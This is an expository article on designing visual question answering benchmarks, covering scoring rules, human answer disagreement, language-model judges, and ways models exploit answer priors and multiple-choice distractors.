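# Visual question answering as a test of machine intelligence: designing benchmarks that are easy to score and hard to solve by shortcuts

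## What a visual question benchmark is, and the two demands on it

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given picture. For example, someone shows a machine a photograph of a pizza and asks, "How many slices of pizza are there?" A VQA benchmark contains many such pictures and questions, with a reference answer or set of answers for each question. A program marks each response against the reference, and a rule turns the marks into a score. Most systems tested today are vision-language models, which are AI models that take pictures and text as input and produce text.

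In older computer vision tasks, such as finding the objects in an image, the question is fixed and only the image changes. In VQA the question changes too, as Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) explain in their early survey, *Visual Question Answering*. Someone building a VQA system cannot know in advance whether the system will have to count, name a colour or judge whether a meal is vegetarian.

That openness made the task attractive as a measure of machine intelligence. In *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*, Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) asked for a task that is "easy to evaluate, yet hard to solve". Marking an answer should be less work than producing one, and a machine should not be able to succeed by using "shortcuts" or "cheats". They arrived at these two demands through image captioning, in which a machine writes a sentence describing a picture.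 They thought captioning met neither demand.

### The case against captions

Captions are hard to score because people disagree about what a good one should include. Zitnick and colleagues show several human captions for a photograph of a man with a beer. The short ones are nearly identical ("A man holding a beer"). The long ones, which many readers would prefer, mention different details, such as a white t-shirt, black curly hair, or the label on the bottle. A program that compares a machine's caption with human ones will therefore tend to give bland captions higher scores.

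In a 2015 captioning competition, an automatic measure and human judges disagreed sharply about whether people or machines wrote better captions. The competition used COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports that captions written by people ranked eighth, behind several machines, on CIDEr, a measure that counts shared phrases and gives rare ones more weight. Human judges, however, rated 63.8% of the human captions as equal to or better than a human reference caption, against 27.3% for the best machine.

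Captioning can also be too easy. One system described a photograph as a giraffe standing on grass next to a tree, but it may not have needed to recognise the three things and how they were arranged, because the training data held many similar giraffe pictures that the same sentence would have suited. Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, had already built a captioner that only reuses captions from its training data. For each new picture, it finds the most similar training pictures (90 in one version, with 450 captions between them) and returns the caption that most resembles the others, ignoring outliers. Zitnick and colleagues report that human judges rated 21.6% of these reused captions as equal to or better than captions people had written for the picture, compared with 27.3% for more elaborate systems that compose their own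 sentences.

So composing captions beat borrowing them. It also did so in Devlin and colleagues' own human study, by a similar margin of about six points (34.0% against 27.6%). But in both comparisons, borrowing, which involves no grasp of language, scored about four fifths as high as the better system. The composing systems also copied a good deal. In *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), Devlin, Cheng and colleagues found that 60.3% of the captions from a recurrent neural network, which writes word by word, already appeared in the training data, compared with 4.8% of captions written by people.

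The repetition may be a fault of the data rather than the task. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues attribute it partly to the COCO photographs, which came from only 80 object categories. Zitnick and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that people everywhere take similar photographs, so a random sample from the web shows the same bias. Their reply seems fair, but they don't measure how much a more varied collection would help.

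Vision-language models now write long, detailed captions. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports, from more than 6,000 head-to-head comparisons, that the best models matched or surpassed human writers. Scoring has also become cheaper. A vision-language model used as a judge ranked captioning systems with a 94.3% correlation to the human ranking, at a cost of $4 per test. But people still disagree about what makes a good caption. The human annotators could not grade single captions consistently from 1 to 5, and when they chose the better of two they agreed only about 78% of the time, mostly because they differed over which parts of the picture deserved emphasis.

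Some newer benchmarks no longer grade a caption's wording. *CaptionQA* (2025) and *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) give the caption to a language model that cannot see the picture and count how many multiple-choice questions about the picture the model answers correctly. *CapProbe* has 25,650 such questions for 346 images. Both benchmarks therefore use visual questions to evaluate captions, which is roughly the direction Zitnick and colleagues wanted the field to take.

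### How the VQA dataset came about

A visual question asks about one feature of a picture, so the answer can be a word or two that a program can check. Finding that answer may still take considerable work. To answer "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", a machine must understand the question, look for glasses, and know what glasses imply about eyesight.

The dataset behind the proposal, the VQA dataset, was released in 2015 and uses 204,721 COCO photographs. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, chose COCO because its pictures show several objects in a rich setting. They recruited question writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In trial runs they asked for questions that would defeat a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot". The toddler prompt produced questions that were too easy, while the robot prompt produced the most varied and difficult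 ones. The final instructions described a robot that could already recognise objects, scenes, facial expressions, colours and textures, and asked workers to stump it with a question that any human could easily answer while looking at the picture. The question also had to require the picture.

Three workers each wrote one question for every picture, and the later workers saw the earlier questions so that they would ask something different. This produced 614,163 questions about photographs. Another 150,000 are about 50,000 clip-art scenes, for a total of about 760,000.

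The clip-art scenes were for researchers interested in reasoning rather than recognition. Workers built them from more than 100 objects, 31 animals, and paper-doll people with movable limbs and eight facial expressions. Because the contents of each scene are known exactly, a researcher can study a question such as "Is this person expecting company?" without needing a program that reliably spots small objects in a photograph.

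Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase and said whether they thought their answer was correct. Having ten answers is useful because "white", "tan" and "off-white" can all be correct for one question, and people sometimes split between "yes" and "no". The scoring rule therefore credits an answer according to how many of the ten workers gave it.

Agrawal and colleagues asked workers to guess how old a person would have to be to answer each question. The workers guessed that a child of three or four could answer 15.3% of the questions, that a child of five to eight could answer another 39.7%, and that only 5.5% required an adult. As Zitnick and colleagues point out, the workers had no training in child development, and nobody tried the questions on children. The guesses still give an idea of how hard the questions are. A typical question is "What are the sheep eating?"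 rather than "What government document is needed to partake in this activity?"

### Earlier visual Turing tests

Others had already proposed testing machines by asking them about pictures. In *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, Malinowski and Fritz (2014) released DAQUAR, a set of 12,468 question-answer pairs that five participants wrote about 1,449 indoor images. The participants could ask anything, but their answers had to be basic colours, numbers, objects from a list of 894 categories, or sets of these, which made automatic marking possible.

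Malinowski and Fritz saw their work as a visual version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation. In *Hard to Cheat* (2015), they argued that a question about a picture forces the machine to answer to the point, whereas in conversation a human judge can read meaning into a vague reply. They also knew that the wording of some questions narrows the possible answers. The answer to "Which object on the table is used for cutting?" is probably a knife or scissors, whatever is on the table. In *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (2014), they treated this as an opportunity for machines to use common sense, though later designers would call it a defect in the question.

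*Visual Turing test for computer vision systems* (Geman, Geman and colleagues, 2015) describes a test designed to counter guessing. A program generates a chain of yes/no questions about a photograph, in the first version a street scene. The first question might be whether there is a person in a certain region, the next whether there is another, and a later one, in an example from Brown University (2015), "Are person1 and person2 talking?" Using statistics from labelled training images, the program selects only questions whose answer, given all the answers so far, is nearly as likely to be yes as no. A human operator supplies the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous, for instance if it is about whether someone is carrying something and most of that person's body is out of sight. The machine under test gives its own answer, then receives the correct one before the next question.

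If the statistics are right, a machine that ignores the photograph should score close to 50%. But the range of questions is limited because they follow fixed forms with a fixed vocabulary, and a person has to vet them picture by picture. The VQA dataset has a wider range because crowd workers could ask almost anything, but it also contains whatever regularities came from their habits.

### Shortcuts, formats and blind tests

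A shortcut is any pattern that lets a model answer correctly without using the ability that the question was meant to test. Borrowing a caption is one example, because the program uses the picture only to find similar ones. Many shortcuts in VQA are cruder and ignore the picture. They rely on a language prior, the tendency of a question's wording to make one answer likely whatever the picture shows. Agrawal and colleagues give the example "What color is the banana?" A model that always answers "yellow" will be right unless the banana is an unusual color.

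*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates two sources of such guesses. A knowledge shortcut uses facts learned in training. Asked "How tall is the refrigerator?", a model can give the usual height of a refrigerator and come close. A statistical shortcut uses regularities in one benchmark's own questions and answers. CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual skills, includes questions about which object is closer, and books are the closer object in 60 of 64 of them. No general fact about books explains this. A designer can correct that imbalance by choosing other pictures, but the refrigerator shortcut is harder to remove because most refrigerators really are about the same height.

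The chance of guessing correctly depends partly on the answer format. In the open-ended format, the model writes its own answer, such as "red" in response to "What color is the ball?" In the multiple-choice format, it picks from a list, such as red, blue, green and white, and the wrong options are called distractors. The chance score, which is the expected score from random guessing, is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A random guess at an open-ended question will rarely be right.

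The VQA dataset comes in both formats. Its multiple-choice version has 18 options per question, so a random guess has about a 6% chance of matching the most common human answer. Agrawal and colleagues included some wrong options that were guesses by people who had not seen the picture, which can mislead a machine that relies on common sense rather than the picture. The ten most popular answers in the dataset, among them "yes", "no", "2" and "white", appear every time so that a machine can't identify a yes/no question from the presence of "yes" and "no" in the options. Correct answers to other, randomly chosen questions fill the remaining places.

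The simplest check for shortcuts that bypass the picture is a blind test, in which the examiner runs the benchmark with the pictures removed and records the result as the blind score. If a model still answers "yellow" to the banana question without the photograph and gets the mark, that mark is no evidence that it used the picture. A blind score well above the chance score means that many questions can be guessed this way. Agrawal and colleagues ran the test on both people and machines when they released the dataset, and the machines' blind scores were higher than is desirable.

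### Cheap to mark, easier to guess

The two demands on a benchmark conflict when it comes to answer length. Short answers are easy to score because a program only has to compare one word with another, and 89.32% of the answers about photographs in the VQA dataset are single words. But short answers are also easier to guess, because there are fewer of them and people use some more often than others. Agrawal and colleagues report that 38.37% of the questions about the photographs take a yes or no answer, and 58.83% of those answers are "yes". Of the answers that are numbers, 26.04% are "2". The thousand most frequent answers cover 82.67% of all the answers in the data available for building a system.

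Zitnick and colleagues warned that someone might find solutions that do not require "true AI", and they hoped to add new questions and pictures as the old ones became too easy. Agrawal and colleagues argued that the short answers are deceptive, since it can take complex reasoning to arrive at a "yes". But whenever "yes" is correct, a machine that gives that answer by default gets the same score as one that reasoned.

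## Can a program mark free answers as people would?

Comparing a machine's answer with people's answers is fair as long as nearly everyone would write the same thing, but often they don't. In the VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues counted an average of 2.70 different answers from the ten workers for each question about a photograph, and 2.39 for each question about a clip-art scene. Agreement was above 95% on yes/no questions but below 76% on the others. Some of this disagreement is only in wording. Two workers who are sure of their answers may write "happy" and "joyful", which a program that compares letters treats as different.

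### How often people disagree, and why

Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, measured how often workers agreed on the answers to 459,861 of the dataset's questions. At least nine of the ten workers gave the same answer on 51.6% of the questions about photographs and 57.6% of those about clip-art scenes. For photographs, workers agreed this closely on 74% of yes/no questions, 49% of questions with a number as the answer, and 35% of the rest. Agreement on number questions was much higher for clip-art scenes (79%), probably because they contain few objects.

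Agreement among the ten workers ranged from complete to none. All ten answered "pizza" when asked what food was on a plate, but they gave ten different answers to "Why is the woman's head blurry?", including "photoshop", "ghost", "movement" and "underage".

Gurari and Grauman list several reasons why workers disagree, which call for different remedies. If workers used synonyms, or one wrote "dog" and another named the breed, a better comparison program could help. If the question is a matter of taste ("Does this picture look scary?") or the picture is unclear, several answers may deserve credit. Sometimes a worker made a mistake.

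Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, cite a later study by Gurari and Grauman as finding that almost half of visual questions have several possible answers. The pair's 2016 counts support a slightly weaker claim, that about half draw real disagreement, because mistakes and synonyms also count as dissent. Gurari and Grauman describe their figures as an upper bound on the variety of answers. They also found some consensus on nearly every question. For 95% of the questions about photographs, at least three workers gave the same answer.

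### Three matching answers for full marks

The scoring rule of the VQA dataset relies on that minimum of consensus. If *n* workers gave the same answer as the machine, the machine's score on the question is

accuracy = min(*n* / 3, 1)

so three matches are enough for full marks. Before comparing, the program changes all letters to lower case, writes numbers as digits, and removes punctuation and articles.

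Scoring people by the same rule means comparing each worker's answer with only the other nine, because an answer would always match itself. To make the machine scores comparable, Agrawal and colleagues scored every machine answer against each of the ten possible sets of nine workers' answers and averaged the results.

Suppose the machine answers "tan" and two of the ten workers also wrote "tan". The answer scores 2/3 in the eight sets that include both workers and 1/3 in the two sets that leave one of them out. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. If three workers wrote "tan", seven sets give full marks and three give 2/3, for an average of 0.9. With four workers, every set contains at least three matches, so the score is 1. An answer that only one worker gave scores 0.3.

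Therefore, no answer to the question about the blurry head can score more than 0.3, however sensible it is. The rule can also be too generous. If six workers say "yes" and four say "no", both answers earn full marks.

Under this rule, even people score only 83.30% overall on questions about photographs. They score 95.77% on yes/no questions and 72.67% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. On questions that begin with "where" they score 43.56%, and on "why" questions only 21.50%. A model that scored 20% on "why" questions would nearly match people, but it would be hard to tell from that score how many of its answers a reader would reject.

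Agrawal and colleagues considered measures less strict than exact matching and rejected them. One was to compare word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that usually surround it. Opposites such as "left" and "right" often appear in similar sentences and so get similar numbers, which means a program using word vectors might give credit for "left" when the correct answer is "right". Another was BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the runs of words two texts share. Almost 90% of the answers are single words, so BLEU is effectively the same as exact matching. It had also agreed poorly with human judgement on captions.

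### Partial credit for related words

Malinowski and Fritz had made the opposite choice for DAQUAR, their earlier dataset of indoor scenes. They thought a machine that answers "carton" when the reference answer is "box" should not get zero. Their measure, WUPS, uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The similarity of two words, WUP, depends on how deep their closest shared category is in the hierarchy compared with the words themselves, and is 1 for identical words.

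Because an answer in DAQUAR can be a set of words, WUPS makes the comparison in both directions. For a machine's answer *A* and a reference answer *T*, the score is

min( ∏ₐ maxₜ WUP(*a*, *t*), ∏ₜ maxₐ WUP(*a*, *t*) )

where *a* runs over the words in *A* and *t* over the words in *T*. The first product takes each word the machine gave, finds the most similar reference word, and multiplies the similarities. The second starts from the reference words. A machine that lists extra objects loses marks in the first product, and one that leaves objects out loses them in the second. If the reference is "table, chair" and the machine answers only "table", the first product is 1, but the second is lower because nothing in the answer matches "chair" exactly.

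Raw similarities can be high even for wrong answers. The survey *Visual question answering: from early developments to recent advances* (2025) gives 0.8667 for "dog" and "cat". Malinowski and Fritz found that a precise answer needs a similarity of around 0.9, so they introduced a threshold and divided every similarity below it by ten. With the threshold at 0.9, answering "cat" for "dog" scores about 0.09. A threshold of 1 amounts to plain accuracy, and a threshold of 0 leaves every similarity unchanged.

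The choice of threshold can make a weak model's score look close to that of people. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2016) report scores for their original neural network, for people, and for a crude program that does not use the picture and gives the most common answer for each broad type of question, such as colour or number.

| Scored on DAQUAR (%) | Plain accuracy | WUPS, threshold 0.9 | WUPS, threshold 0 |
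|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.20 | 50.82 | 67.27 |
| Neural network | 19.43 | 25.28 | 62.00 |
| Most common answer per question type | 11.35 | 19.55 | 61.66 |

People lead the network by about 31 points on plain accuracy. On WUPS with the threshold at 0, they lead by about 5, and the crude program practically ties with the network, so that setting is nearly useless for comparing systems. A threshold of 0.9 keeps most of the differences.

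DAQUAR originally had one reference answer per question. Malinowski and colleagues collected more, about five for each test question, and tried two reasonable ways of scoring against them. One averages the score over all the people who answered, which favours mainstream answers. The other counts only the closest match. When they marked the same human answers for exact agreement, people scored 36.78% by the average and 60.50% by the closest match, a difference of about 24 points.

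Luo and colleagues kept exact matching but lengthened the list of acceptable answers. They worked on GQA, a dataset in which a program generates the questions and answers from a structured description of each picture. Each question has only one reference answer. For "Who is holding the bat?" it is "batter", so a model that answers "batsman" gets no credit. In a manual check of 600 questions, they found that 9.1% had an acceptable synonym or broader term, 7.0% had several correct answers, and 6.7% had a wrong reference answer.

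Luo and colleagues built a set of alternatives for each reference answer, taking candidates from WordNet, another knowledge base, and two collections of word vectors. As Agrawal and colleagues had expected, the vectors produced some bad candidates, such as "man" for "woman". To remove these, Luo and colleagues replaced the reference word with the candidate in 50 sentences and used a language model to estimate whether each new sentence followed from the original. They dropped candidates with an average below 0.5 and kept the best six. A machine that gives one of these alternatives receives that alternative's average as its score.

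LXMERT, a leading model of the time, rose from 60.06% to 64.55% on GQA. VQA v2, the 2017 successor to the VQA dataset, already has ten answers per question, and LXMERT's score there rose by less than a point. Three people also checked the lists, and the entries they approved overlapped 80.5% with the automatic ones. No single source of candidates reached 60% overlap.

However, the sentence test tends to accept vaguer words, because if a woman is wearing a dress, then a person is wearing a dress. The list for "women" includes "people", which is a poor answer to "Who is wearing the dress?" Because each list is attached to a word, it cannot take account of the particular question.

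### LAVE and the first judge models

By 2023, many models were answering questions from benchmarks they had not trained on. They had not learned the short style of the reference answers, so exact matching penalised them for answering differently. In *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) measured this effect by collecting about 22,100 answers from several models on three benchmarks and having five people mark each one right or wrong.

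In 16.33% of cases, the VQA rule gave less than half marks to an answer that at least four of the five people had accepted. It gave more than half marks to an answer that people had rejected in only 1.72% of cases. To find out why the rule was so strict, Mañas and colleagues read 400 of the wrongly rejected answers. In 34.25% of these cases the question had several good answers, in 27.75% the model's answer was more or less detailed than the workers' answers, and in 21% it used a synonym (a case could fall under more than one heading). For instance, the answer "american" for a flag got zero because the workers had written "usa" and "united states of america".

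LAVE uses a language model to judge whether a free answer is correct. The judge receives the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, along with eight worked examples. It writes a short reason and then a rating of 1, 2 or 3, which LAVE converts to 0, 0.5 or 1. The middle rating is for ambiguous or incomplete answers. LAVE removes any reference answer that is less than a quarter as common as the most common one, so that one worker's mistake doesn't affect the rating.

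The judge is not given the picture. Mañas and colleagues tried giving it a caption, but this made little difference overall. They also looked at 100 cases themselves and needed the picture in only 12, because the reference answers already contained most of the relevant information.

Spearman correlation measures how closely LAVE and other scoring methods match people's ranking of answers. It is 1 when two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. LAVE with GPT-3.5 as the judge had a correlation of 0.69 with human marks, against 0.60 for the VQA rule. A version of the VQA rule that gives partial credit for similar spelling scored 0.64. It takes almost no computation, but it is unreliable for numbers, where a single different digit can make an answer wrong. BERTScore, a newer measure based on word vectors, scored only 0.31, which supports the original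 decision to avoid such vectors for short answers.

LAVE helped most where there was a single reference answer. For one model's answers on such a benchmark, the correlation with human marks rose from 0.41 to 0.60. On yes/no questions the old rule was better, at 0.91 against 0.88. One reason is that 38.42% of these questions had both "yes" and "no" among their reference answers, which made them harder for the judge to mark correctly. The human marks are also an imperfect standard, since agreement among the five people was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mañas and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous questions and answers.

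### Newer judges on visual questions

A more recent comparison, *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025), covers both text and pictures. Native speakers from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine wrote questions about things that are well known in their own countries but little known abroad. Some of the questions are about a photograph, such as "Which Slovak cave is in the picture?" Two native speakers marked each answer. The judge models did answer matching, checking only whether the free answer agreed with the reference answer.

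The table gives the correlation between each automatic measure and the human marks, answer by answer.

| Measure | Text questions | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model: LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.790 | 0.807 |
| Judge model: M-Prometheus | 0.707 | 0.699 |
| chrF (shared runs of letters) | 0.594 | 0.409 |
| BLEURT (a network trained on human ratings) | 0.552 | 0.450 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.477 | 0.370 |

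The two judges did about as well on visual questions as on text, while the other measures dropped by 0.10 to 0.19. Libovický and colleagues suggest that overlap measures do well on text because so many answers are names, which a response either contains or doesn't. They don't explain why this helps less with pictures. The difference is even larger when they average the marks for each model and compare the rankings. LLaMA 3.3 ranked the vision-language models exactly as people did, while BERTScore had a negative correlation with the human ranking. These figures mean little, though, because they cover only a handful of models.

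High agreement can also hide errors when most answers are wrong. On the Slovak visual questions asked in Slovak, people accepted about 13 answers in 100, and LLaMA 3.3 rejected 4 of those 13. It still agreed with people about 95% of the time because it correctly rejected nearly all the wrong answers. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed 87% of the time. For the strongest open model on these questions, people accepted 23.7% of the answers and LLaMA 3.3 accepted 18.6%.

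Two studies from 2026 report closer agreement. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos*, which used open questions about long videos, a judge and two human annotators agreed on 95.8% of the marks, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 93.7%. However, the annotators saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether it was right, which probably raised the agreement.

*MemEye* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember what they have seen, avoids this problem because its annotator worked independently. The judge and the annotator agreed on 69 of 71 answers. Both disagreements were over the same question about a route. The reference answer described the route by what the surroundings looked like, while the models described it by landmarks. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only 71 answers. With only one annotator, it also can't show whether a second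 person would have agreed with the first.

### Leniency, long answers and a change of judge

Judges that accept too much usually do so because a wrong answer sounds relevant. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" Exact matching would not make that mistake, and Mañas and colleagues think this is why the VQA rule did well compared with LAVE when scoring models that were often wrong. Newer judges still have the problem. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions about pictures, had people rate GPT-5-mini's verdicts. It traces most of the poorly rated ones to superficial keyword matching or too much leniency.

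Judges have more room to be lenient when answers are long. In *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected questions with pictures from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people write explanations rather than single words. The reference answers average 173 words. Ten experts, each in a different field, gave 1,200 ratings to answers from six models, marking each answer as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1).

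With LLaMA 2, now an old model, as the judge, the average marks for the six models had a correlation of 0.975 with the experts' averages. METEOR, which counts shared words and allows for synonyms and word endings, reached 0.971, and six models are too few to show which of the two matches the experts' marks more closely.

LLaMA 2 marked the model BLIP-2 far higher than the experts did. In a larger run on about 2,000 questions, LLaMA 2 gave BLIP-2 an average of 0.53 and mPLUG-Owl 0.62. The experts, on their 200 questions, gave them 0.10 and 0.57. The two samples differ, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap for BLIP-2. Someone who saw only LLaMA 2's marks would think that the two models were nearly equal and that BLIP-2 was right about half the time.

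Correlation misses this kind of error because it doesn't depend on the overall level of the marks. A judge that marked every answer 0.4 higher than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 judge models on text questions, found that a high correlation did not guarantee human-like marking. A measure such as Cohen's kappa is a better check because it compares the marks one by one and corrects for chance agreement. Some studies now report kappa, including *MemEye*, where it was 0.94.

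Changing the judge can also change the scores, though there is little direct evidence of this for visual answers. The closest study is *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), in which GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, judged whether a verb described what was happening in a picture. On a set of 100 images, both accepted more verbs than people did, and their judgments also differed from each other. However, they had no reference answer, which makes the task harder than answer matching.

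Newer judges agree better when they have clearer instructions or a reference. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, four judges from OpenAI and Google marked the same 250 responses, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory that does not focus on pictures, used the open model Qwen3-32B as its judge. The judge's verdicts matched GPT-5.4's in 92.8% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 91.8%, so replacing it with either model would change seven or eight marks in a hundred. Many of these changes may cancel out, but a two-point difference between models marked by different judges is weak evidence that one is better, so the judge's name and version belong next to the score.

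Judges are also slower and more expensive than exact matching. LAVE writes out a reason for every mark, and its best version needed paid access to GPT-3.5. Mañas and colleagues therefore recommend the old rule while a model is in development and LAVE for the final benchmark. Chen and colleagues considered LLaMA 2 too expensive for their full test set of 63,746 questions, so they ran it on about 2,000. Libovický and colleagues left M-Prometheus off their public scoring site because they lacked the hardware. The caption judge that Cheng and colleagues tested shows that costs have come down since the first judges.

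### A correct answer without the picture

Even a program whose marks always matched people's would check only the answer, so it would still give credit to a model that guessed "yellow" for the banana's color without using the image.

Automatic scores can stay almost the same when a model is denied the picture, even if most of the questions require it. Chen and colleagues tested mPLUG-Owl on Stack Exchange questions with and without their pictures, keeping the accompanying text in both cases. Without the pictures, its ROUGE-L score fell from 0.16 to 0.14 and its BERTScore stayed at 0.76. The LLaMA 2 judge gave similar results on a smaller sample. Yet when Chen and colleagues checked 105 of the questions by hand, 65.7% could not be answered without the picture.

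## The same questions in two formats: multiple choice against open answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because a program only has to check which option the model picked. But the options also give the model information about the answer. Several studies have measured how much this helps by asking the same questions with and without options.

On the photographs in the VQA dataset, the best model that Agrawal and colleagues tested scored 62.70% with 18 answer options and 57.75% without them, a difference of about five points.

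Each list contains the workers' most common answer, the popular and random answers, and three guesses from people who had not seen the picture. If those people did not give three different guesses, Agrawal and colleagues added answers to similar questions. More than one option can earn marks, because the score still depends on how many of the ten workers gave the chosen answer.

In both formats, the model ranked possible answers and returned the top one. It chose from the 1,000 most frequent answers in the open-ended format and from the 18 options in the multiple-choice format, so the options could help only by ruling answers out. On yes/no questions they made almost no difference (80.52% with options, 80.50% without), presumably because the wording already showed that the answer was yes or no. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number, the score rose from 43.08% to 53.01%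 with options. A version of the model given only the question gained slightly more overall than the full model did, so the gain has little to do with vision.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of the extra marks in multiple choice are luck. Suppose a model knows a fraction *p* of the answers and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest. If *c* = 1/*k* is the chance score, the model's expected score is *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Solving for *p* gives the usual correction for guessing:

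*p* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If a model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 55% on four-option questions means it can answer (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, or 40%, of them without guessing. With ten options, the same model would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46, or 46%. The nine-point drop comes entirely from fewer lucky guesses.

The formula is meant for a model that either identifies the right answer or guesses at random from all four options. A model that always ruled out two options and guessed between the other two would score 50% on average, and the formula would estimate that it had identified a third of the answers.

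The correction can also be too harsh when the distractors are tempting. *GRAB* (2024), a benchmark about reading graphs, asked for the same values with and without five answer options, using distractors close to the true value. Most models did better with the options, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 41.8% to 31.8%. The correction lowers that 31.8% to about 15%, far below the model's score without options.

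### Clues in the distractors

A model can also beat chance by learning which options tend to be correct. Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, found this in Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question and distractors written by people. Their small neural network takes a picture, a question and one candidate answer, and estimates how likely the three are to belong together. It picks the candidate with the highest estimate. It scored 67.1%, the best result at the time.

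A version trained on only the candidate answers, without the question or the picture, scored 52.9%, about twice the chance score of 25%. One earlier system that used both the question and the picture had scored 52.1%, and a more elaborate one had scored 55.6%.

Much of what these networks learned seems to have been specific to Visual7W. A version given the picture and the answers but not the question scored 63.8% on Visual7W after training on that dataset. When Jabri and colleagues trained it on the VQA dataset instead, it scored only 29.4% on the same test, although both datasets use COCO photographs.

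*Being Negative but Constructively* (Chao, Hu and Sha, 2017) traced the clue to the people writing distractors, who tended to choose phrases that were seldom correct answers elsewhere. In the training data, each correct answer appeared as a distractor 7.2 times on average, whereas an even mix would have produced 10.7.

A simple count can exploit this. For each option, Chao and colleagues took the number of times it had been correct in training and divided it by that number plus a third of the times it had been a distractor, since each question has three distractors. An answer that had been correct six times and a distractor three times gets 6 / (6 + 1) = 0.86, and an answer that never appeared in training gets 0.5. Picking the option with the highest value scored 48.73%.

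### Writing better distractors

Chao and colleagues set three requirements for distractors. They should seem plausible to someone who sees only the question, and to someone who sees only the picture. They should be correct answers to other questions as often as the right answer is. The first two requirements are hard to meet at once, because an answer that fits both the question and the picture is usually right.

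Chao and colleagues therefore gave each question three distractors that were correct answers to similar questions and three that were correct answers to other questions about the same picture. A program used the WordNet similarity from Malinowski and Fritz's WUPS measure to remove candidates too close in meaning to the right answer. The team then retrained the network on the new options.

| Score on Visual7W (%) | Original 4 options | Rebuilt 7 options |
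|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 52.9 | 17.7 |
| Picture and answers | 62.4 | 23.6 |
| Question and answers | 58.2 | 37.8 |
| Picture, question and answers | 65.7 | 52.0 |
| People, with everything | 88.4 | 84.1 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 14.3 |

The number of options also changed, so correcting for guessing makes the scores easier to compare. With the rebuilt options, the answers-only network's corrected score fell from 37% to 4%, and people's fell from 85% to 81%. The rebuilt options removed nearly all of the clue to the right answer without making the questions much harder for people.

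Both kinds of distractor were necessary. When all of them came from other questions about the same picture, a network given the question but not the picture scored 84.1%, as high as one that was also given the picture. For example, if the question is what color a ball is and only one option is a color, it can be answered without the picture.

The method helped less on the VQA dataset, where many answers are "yes" and the only sensible distractor is "no". The similarity filter also failed to remove some synonyms of the right answer, so an option could be marked wrong even though it meant the same thing. "Lady" and "woman" had a similarity score of 0.632, lower than the 0.857 for "cat" and "dog".

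### Rotating the options

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the answer options but makes the marking stricter. It has 3,217 questions with two to four options each. A model answers each question as many times as it has options, with the list shifted by one place each time, and gets the mark only if every answer is right.

In one example, the picture shows four apples and the options are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Over four rounds, the correct answer moves from A to D, then C, then B. The model picked "4" in three rounds and "1" in the other, so it got no credit. A random guesser has a 1 in 256 chance of answering all four rounds correctly, and a model that always picks "A" never does. The test takes less than four times as much computation as asking once, because it can stop at the first mistake.

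Every model that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower under this rule. GPT-4V fell by 10.8 points to 74.3%. InternLM-XComposer2 was the least affected, falling by 4.7 points to 79.1%. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, so nearly all of its original score had come from guessing or from a preference for certain answer positions. Rotation also widened the gap between some models, such as the two versions of LLaVA-v1.5, where the larger led the smaller by 2.1 points before rotation and by 4.7 after.

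The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the number of options grows. *MangaUB* (2024), a benchmark about Japanese comics, has up to seven options per question, so it adds a more lenient score that counts a question as correct if the model picks the right answer in a clear majority of the rotations.

Rotation deals with the order of the options, but models' answers also depend on how the list is formatted. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) kept the rotation and varied the labels (such as A/B/C or 1/2/3), the punctuation after them, and the separators between options, which gave 48 layouts with the same meaning. On one dataset, A-OKVQA, changing the layout moved LLaVA-OV from second-last to first among seven models, a difference of nearly 50 points.

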